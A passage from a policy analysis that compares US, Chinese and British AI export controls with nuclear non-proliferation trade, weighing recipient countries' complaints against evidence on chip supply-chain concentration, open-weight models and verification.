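The Commerce Department launched the export programme that October. Another stated goal is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In 2026 the department invited groups of companies to propose standing packages, which American officials would present to foreign buyers, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that the government has also announced new financing, including a World Bank fund.

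This programme does not create tiers, because a country that declines a package is no worse off under it. The packages resemble Rosatom's combined offer of a reactor, fuel and a loan, and a buyer that takes everything from one supplier may find it hard to switch to another. But the Commerce Department now promotes AI exports while also deciding who needs a licence for the chips.

In June 2026 the department extended its restrictions from chips to AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, cut off access to two of its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after what it described as a national security order from the department. According to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), Henna Virkkunen gave the European Union's response in almost the same words as in January 2025. Anthropic has since publicly released a newer version of Fable, but the episode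 showed European customers that an American order could interrupt a service they were already using.

A new chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the old framework. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't import. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides these companies with significant computing power. The threshold is 12 million units, or about 760 of the chips behind the 2025 limits. Data centres that already serve these companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

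The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If a Malaysian and an American company build identical data centres in Malaysia, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence.

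One security argument for this exemption is that American authorities can investigate and punish a company more easily at home than abroad. American officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips. But the exemption depends on a company's nationality, not on how well it guards its chips. A careful Malaysian company could have received more credit for its security under the 2025 framework, which offered national status to anyone who met the standards.

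Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the US rule could end the region's data-centre boom. It is too early to know whether it will, because the rule is less than three weeks old and the bureau is taking comments until January.

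### China's draft controls and Britain's compact

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register in advance until the list is final.

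As reported, the draft sorts technologies, not countries, so it would not create formal tiers. Officials could still create informal ones by approving licences for some countries and refusing them for others. Because online access is exempt, foreign customers could buy a restricted model's answers from the Chinese company that runs it, but might not be allowed to run it on their own computers. Nuclear suppliers similarly sell enriched uranium while keeping their centrifuges. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

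Britain's proposal is broader and much less developed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

The compact would not create tiers if every country accepted the same duties, and the announcement does not give some states a right to AI that others lack. The independent checks will affect competition more than any other part of the compact. Smaller AI powers would share West Germany's 1967 grievance if the leading American and Chinese companies escaped checks that everyone else had to accept.

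### Bargains modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Some researchers have proposed tiers that come with compensation, like the promise of peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civil nuclear help. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely with other countries, and working together to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement, mainly by controlling access to chips and cloud computing.

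In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compare ways to govern a powerful technology with military uses. They think only one multilateral option, which they call "non-proliferation+", has a strong historical precedent. It combines limits on who may have the technology with shared norms on how to use it. They also consider an international monopoly, in which states would control the technology jointly.

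Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, concentrate on what the other countries would receive. They group the options into sharing inputs to AI, such as computing power; sharing access to AI systems; and sharing the money AI earns. They also distinguish between the reasons for sharing, which include economic development, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and winning support for international rules.

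These options would pay different people. Suppose rich countries set aside $100 million a year for a country that agrees not to develop frontier AI. If they spend it on access to an American model, the money goes to an American AI company and the country gets a service. If they spend it on chips for a local data centre, most of the money may go to Nvidia, but a local company gets a business it can expand. If they give the country cash, it can choose any supplier, perhaps a Chinese one.

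| Arrangement | Who would supply the benefit | Who would be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | AI and chip companies in the member states | Those companies, by users or by the members' taxpayers, unless they donated the service |
| Non-proliferation+ | Companies in the states that kept frontier AI | Those companies |
| International monopoly | A joint body | The joint body, and through it the states that owned it |
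| Shared inputs | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Those companies at first, then local operators |
| Shared access | AI companies | Those companies, unless they gave access away |
| Shared proceeds | Leading companies or their governments | The recipient states |

The AI proposals are outlines, not contracts, so the payments described here are inferred from who would own the technology. But the pattern resembles that of nuclear fuel, where Britain's financing of enriched uranium for Ukraine in 2026 gave Ukraine fuel and Urenco an order. Shared access to AI would help a country that needs better medical or teaching software, much as a fuel reserve helps a country with one reactor. It would do little for a country that wants an AI industry, and a supplier could withdraw it in a dispute.

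Sharing proceeds avoids this problem because recipients don't become customers, but it depends on the leading companies or governments continuing to pay. France, for example, blocked the Eurodif dividends that Iran was entitled to. An international monopoly would give its members more control if the states without frontier AI had real votes in it.

### The four nuclear complaints applied to AI

Recipient states say that nuclear controls keep newcomers out of the most valuable part of the industry. The 2025 framework would have supported the same complaint about AI. It let countries in the middle group develop ordinary models but was meant to keep frontier training out of those countries. In one respect this was stricter than the nuclear rules, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows any member to enrich uranium under safeguards. With the framework gone, the complaint is strongest in the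 five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out. Licences could delay data centres there, but they do not set a national limit on chips.

The second complaint is that consent rights keep buyers dependent after a sale. Chip buyers in the 2025 top group had to promise not to pass chips to companies outside it without American permission, or rent them to such companies for frontier training. A company with special status could fine-tune a frontier model in the middle group only if the extra training used no more than 25% of the original computation. The November 2026 rule also applies to chips after delivery. Taking on a large Chinese customer a year later can require an American licence, even if the data centre's current owner wasn't part of the original sale. The United States has a similar right to approve what South Korea does with its spent fuel.

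The AI rules also had a counterpart to unequal inspection and the risk to trade secrets. Under the framework, companies with either status, including American cloud companies, had to report their chips twice a year and allow on-site reviews of their records. But only those with national status had to give the bureau their customer lists. A Polish cloud company would have been reporting to the government of its largest competitors, whereas a German manufacturer in 1967 feared inspectors from an international agency. The bureau had a security reason to ask for the lists, since a customer might be working for the Chinese army, and there is no evidence that it would have passed them on.

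Recipients also accuse suppliers of bending their rules for a sale, and the American record on China makes that accusation harder to dismiss. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved from refusing licences for certain advanced chips to deciding case by case. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), include tests by an independent laboratory and screening of remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. If American customers took a million chips of one type, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau, ten times as many as the 2025 framework would have allowed Poland over three years without special status or a government arrangement.

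In March 2026 US officials were also discussing a rule under which foreign buyers of more than 200,000 chips might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees in return for access, according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. A guarantee against smuggling would make a sale safer, but an investment in an American data centre would not, so a government that accepted the investment instead would be granting an exception to its own security rule in exchange for money.

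## Where the comparison with nuclear trade fails for AI

Countries under American chip rules make complaints much like those of nuclear recipient states, but a complaint that is fair about nuclear trade may not be fair about AI. Enrichment companies keep their technology secret, their product has no free substitute, and inspectors can measure whether a plant is making reactor fuel or weapons material. AI differs on all three points, and some of these differences weaken the recipients' complaint while others strengthen it.

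The argument against applying the complaint about nuclear trade to AI is that AI spreads easily. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 while governments built only two, and that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that much of AI is fairly easy to replicate once someone has paid for the original innovation. If that is right, a government that tried to protect its AI companies with export controls would mostly fail, and the states it excluded would lose little. This argument applies to many models but not to the chips that train and run them.

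### Who owns the bottlenecks

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for each stage of the AI supply chain. The table shows those figures alongside the 2025 HHI for enrichment capacity.

| Market | Largest sellers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Top provider has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three have 63% | 1,410 |
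| Uranium enrichment | Rosatom has about 45% | 3,130 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | Top firm has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML has 100% | about 10,000 |

The memory figure illustrates the method. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States hold the whole market. If the largest has 57% and the others have 22% and 21%, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. Where a source groups small sellers together, Akimitsu includes them in the market total but adds nothing to the index for them, so the result is a lower bound.

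Models and cloud services are much less concentrated than enrichment, for which Rothwell's 2008 concentration index was a little over 3,000. Memory is somewhat more concentrated than enrichment, and packaging and lithography are far more so.

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from one day's traffic, on 20 July 2026, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Its customers probably switch between models more than most people do, and the data leave out anyone who uses a developer's own app or has a direct contract. The index also measures usage rather than revenue, which gives cheap models with many users more weight than they would have by sales. The cloud figure covers all cloud infrastructure, not just AI. The packaging estimate comes from a market research firm, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if TSMC had only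 80%, the index would be at least 6,400.

Akimitsu also calculates a concentration index by the nationality of the organisations that produce frontier models. It rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040. A country that both the American and Chinese governments refused to supply would have few other suppliers, however hard the companies within those two countries compete.

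Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea were all in the top group of the AI Diffusion Framework, though none of them has a leading frontier developer. Their companies don't clearly gain from limits on who may buy chips. If Washington blocks a sale to a Polish buyer when chips are scarce, the chip goes to another customer and Taiwan's TSMC earns the same, but when chips are plentiful, TSMC loses an order. Controls that keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese chipmakers protect TSMC from competitors but reduce sales for the Dutch equipment maker ASML. These mixed effects weaken the claim that the states with frontier AI would write the rules to enrich their own firms.

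The AI supply chain also gives some countries bargaining power that nuclear recipients have lacked. South Korea needs American consent to enrich American uranium, but it makes memory chips that American AI companies need. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Other countries, including Poland and Kenya, have no comparable export to restrict.

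The concentration makes the complaint stronger for a country that controls no bottleneck. Brazil could enrich uranium with centrifuges its navy developed, at a high cost but without a foreign supplier's permission. A country that can't buy leading-edge chips has no such option, because it would need ASML's machines to make them. The export rules can exclude a country more completely because of ASML's position, though they did not create that position.

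### Free models as a substitute

AI developers regularly publish the weights of models only slightly behind the best, whereas enrichment companies do not give away their slightly older centrifuge designs.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December, using a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

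The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

These estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions, which suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A state that hosts those companies might get to use such models before anyone else.

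Even so, many governments find open weights good enough to build on. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 model projects that disclose their approach, 19 start from an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both.

Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, an earlier release, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Compressed to four bits each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. A buyer with the 1,700 chips a year that the AI Diffusion Framework allowed without a licence could have run more than a hundred copies. That is enough for a ministry or a large bank, but not for a whole country, and training a successor to Kimi would take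 many more chips.

Open weights also limit what the sellers of closed models can charge. In September, Mozilla listed an open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Suppose a country's companies spend $100 million a year on a closed model, and an open one would be good enough for 60% of the work. At 30% of the price, that work would cost them $18 million instead of $60 million. The customers would save $42 million, and the closed model's seller would lose $60 million in revenue.

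The seller could recover that $60 million under a regime that also restricted open weights. Governments couldn't recall models people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But if all new open-weight releases stopped, the gap between open and closed models would grow from three months today to about fifteen after a year, assuming closed models kept improving. Customers who needed current capabilities would have to return to closed models.

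The American government has considered steps in this direction. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington would almost certainly put some Chinese companies on a trade blacklist to protect investment in American frontier models. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes narrower measures, such as procurement bans and technical defences that make it harder to train a model on a competitor's answers.

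Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open models closed minds* rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls open weights important for competition. Each company's position suits its business, since OpenAI mainly sells closed models and Microsoft rents out computers that customers can use to run open ones.

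Ball may be right that free competition reduces the money available for frontier research. But a government that restricted open weights for that reason would be protecting its companies' revenue directly, so it could not describe their gain as a side effect of security policy.

Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* also raises a security concern, warning that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with little effort. Governments therefore face a choice that nuclear suppliers do not. Unrestricted open weights give excluded states a good substitute, but they are also available to anyone who wants to misuse them. Restricting them may improve security, but it also removes the main reason to think that access tiers would do little for incumbents.

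The Centre also warns Europeans that relying on Chinese open weights would replace one dependency with another. That is true of future models, which Moonshot could stop publishing, but less true of the models a country already has. Unlike a reactor, which eventually needs new fuel, those models keep working without the developer's help.

### Telling civil use from military use

Nuclear suppliers can sell a country most of the benefits of nuclear power while withholding the technology most useful for a bomb. Reactor fuel is far less enriched than weapons uranium, and inspectors can measure the difference. Inspectors weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave a plant, test the uranium's enrichment, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work.

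Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the boundary is between civilian and military nuclear activity. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, although Orano reprocesses fuel for power reactors. They also write that nearly 50 countries buy American fuel and agree not to enrich. Most American agreements, though, only require a country to ask for consent before enriching. Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk that a state can come very close to a bomb without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors can still measure how close it has come.

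AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and confirm that nobody had moved them, but the same chips might be used to design proteins one week and to train a model for cyberattacks the next. Robichaud adds that separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough, because safety researchers also worry about civil systems that nobody can control.

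Restrictions on AI harm the recipient more than restrictions on enrichment plants do, because the supplier can't hold back only the dangerous part of AI. A country can still run reactors, hospitals and factories as before under a limit on enrichment plants, whereas limiting AI chips or the best models affects ordinary businesses in every industry.

It also makes it harder for a recipient to earn better treatment. Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under inspection, which gives other governments some assurance about their activities. A Polish company with national status under the AI Diffusion Framework would have had to show where its chips were and who its customers were, but neither would prove what the customers were computing. In 1967 the American negotiator could reassure West Germany by limiting inspection to nuclear material, whereas AI inspectors might have to examine programs and data,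 which may be what a company most wants to keep secret.

There may be technical ways around this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes two proposals. Hickey wants developers to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, and Baker thinks verification could become manageable if it concentrates on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Until such methods exist, the lack of a clear boundary strengthens the recipients' complaint about cost. But it also strengthens the security case for restrictions, because suppliers have no harmless version of frontier AI to offer, and it weakens the charge that security is only a pretext.

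### Buying fuel and renting AI

A country that gives up enrichment loses very little of its economy. Akimitsu uses the standard rule that a rise in an input's price affects the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Even if the price of enrichment doubled, nuclear power would therefore cost at most about 5% more.

Suppose a country generates 50 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year at $100 per megawatt-hour, or $5 billion in total. Enrichment then costs it at most $250 million a year. If its companies and government came to spend $10 billion a year on AI services, a doubling of AI prices would cost them another $10 billion, at least 40 times the added cost if enrichment prices doubled. The AI spending figure is only an assumption, but AI has uses throughout an economy, while enriched uranium has very few.

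Customers would also feel a loss of supply sooner with AI. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after an American government order, customers lost a service they were using.

An AI supplier is easier to replace than a manufacturer of fuel assemblies. Many companies could switch to a different AI model within days or weeks. A dispute with one AI company is therefore less serious than a dispute with a fuel manufacturer, but a dispute with the American government could affect access to several of the best providers at once.

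Renting AI may still be a good deal for a country if access is reliable and sellers compete. Most countries import their airliners and computer operating systems, and their companies often gain more from using these products than they would from trying to make them. But a country that is only allowed to rent AI has fewer chances to train its own engineers or adapt the technology to its own language, and it has few alternatives if the terms get worse. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, control over how AI is built and used at home has gone from a niche concern to a priority for many countries.

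### No Article IV for AI

Countries that import nuclear technology can appeal to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no AI treaty yet seems to contain an equivalent. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives countries no right to chips or models.

China has come closest to making a promise. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Atlantic Council. The next day, President Xi Jinping pledged to help developing countries build their AI capacity. A pledge in a speech is much easier to abandon than a treaty, and China's draft export controls followed three months later.

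The lack of a treaty weakens the recipients' legal case. Poland could call the AI Diffusion Framework unfair, but not a breach of a promise to share AI. But recipients have also given nothing up in return for access. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have promised never to build them, whereas Poland has made no comparable promise about frontier AI and is free to develop it or buy it from China. If governments adopted a bargain such as Chips for Peace, excluded states would have a promise to appeal to, and their complaint would be more like the one over nuclear trade.

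Without a treaty, a supplier can also change its terms quickly. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework four months after publishing it. *The open weight paradox* recounts that in December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue.

That fee is one of the clearest examples of a supplier relaxing its rules for money. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India offered companies only the prospect of future orders, whereas the government that enforces the chip restriction takes a share of each sale. It may have had other reasons to allow the sales, such as keeping Chinese customers dependent on American chips, but the fee does not prevent misuse.

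### What the analogy can and cannot show

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and concluded that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies are very different. It provides concepts for describing strategic competition and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz does not think governments can simply copy nuclear institutions, and many of the works warn against copying the IAEA in particular.

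One warning about fairness comes from Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews. They expect rivals to reject an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead, seeing it as an attempt to preserve that country's dominance. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, for the same reason. Hatz also notes the risk that a "club" of advanced states would create or deepen global inequality, a criticism that others have made of the nuclear rules.

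The review probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that examine a nuclear case closely and make recommendations for AI. Authors who think the analogy is a waste of time are unlikely to write such a study. The works are also limited because nuclear weapons are a single case, and nobody can rerun their history with different rules.

Hatz sorts the literature into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety. None of these categories covers whether the rules favour particular companies. Researchers can learn from nuclear history what to look for, such as who is allowed to apply for an export licence, as the Westinghouse-KHNP settlement showed. But they can't use it to estimate how much an AI company would gain from a rule. For that, they would need prices, market shares and licensing records from a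 regime that had operated for some time.

With that limit in mind, the table compares the recipients' four main claims about nuclear trade with their counterparts in AI.

| Recipients' claim | Nuclear evidence | AI counterpart | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls keep newcomers out | Strong for enrichment, where they probably excluded one serious competitor and perhaps two or three more; weak for reactors | Limits on chips make frontier training harder, but good open-weight models follow within months | **Holds for training frontier models.** Weak for using AI, unless the regime also restricts open weights |
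| Consent rights keep buyers dependent | South Korea needs American consent for its fuel plans, and export approval gave Westinghouse leverage over KHNP | Chip buyers face limits on resale and rental, and access to a closed model can end overnight | **Holds, more strongly than for fuel, when a country rents closed models.** Does not apply to weights it has already downloaded |
| Unequal inspection exposes trade secrets | The legal inequality is real, but there is little sign of lost business | Only companies with national status had to hand over customer lists, and checking how they use chips could expose much more | **Plausible but untested**, because companies never had to comply with the framework |
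| Suppliers bend their rules for a sale | India and Saudi Arabia got easier terms, though security and diplomacy also played a part | Washington allowed chip sales to China in return for 25% of the money | **Holds**, and the payment to the government is more direct than in the nuclear cases |
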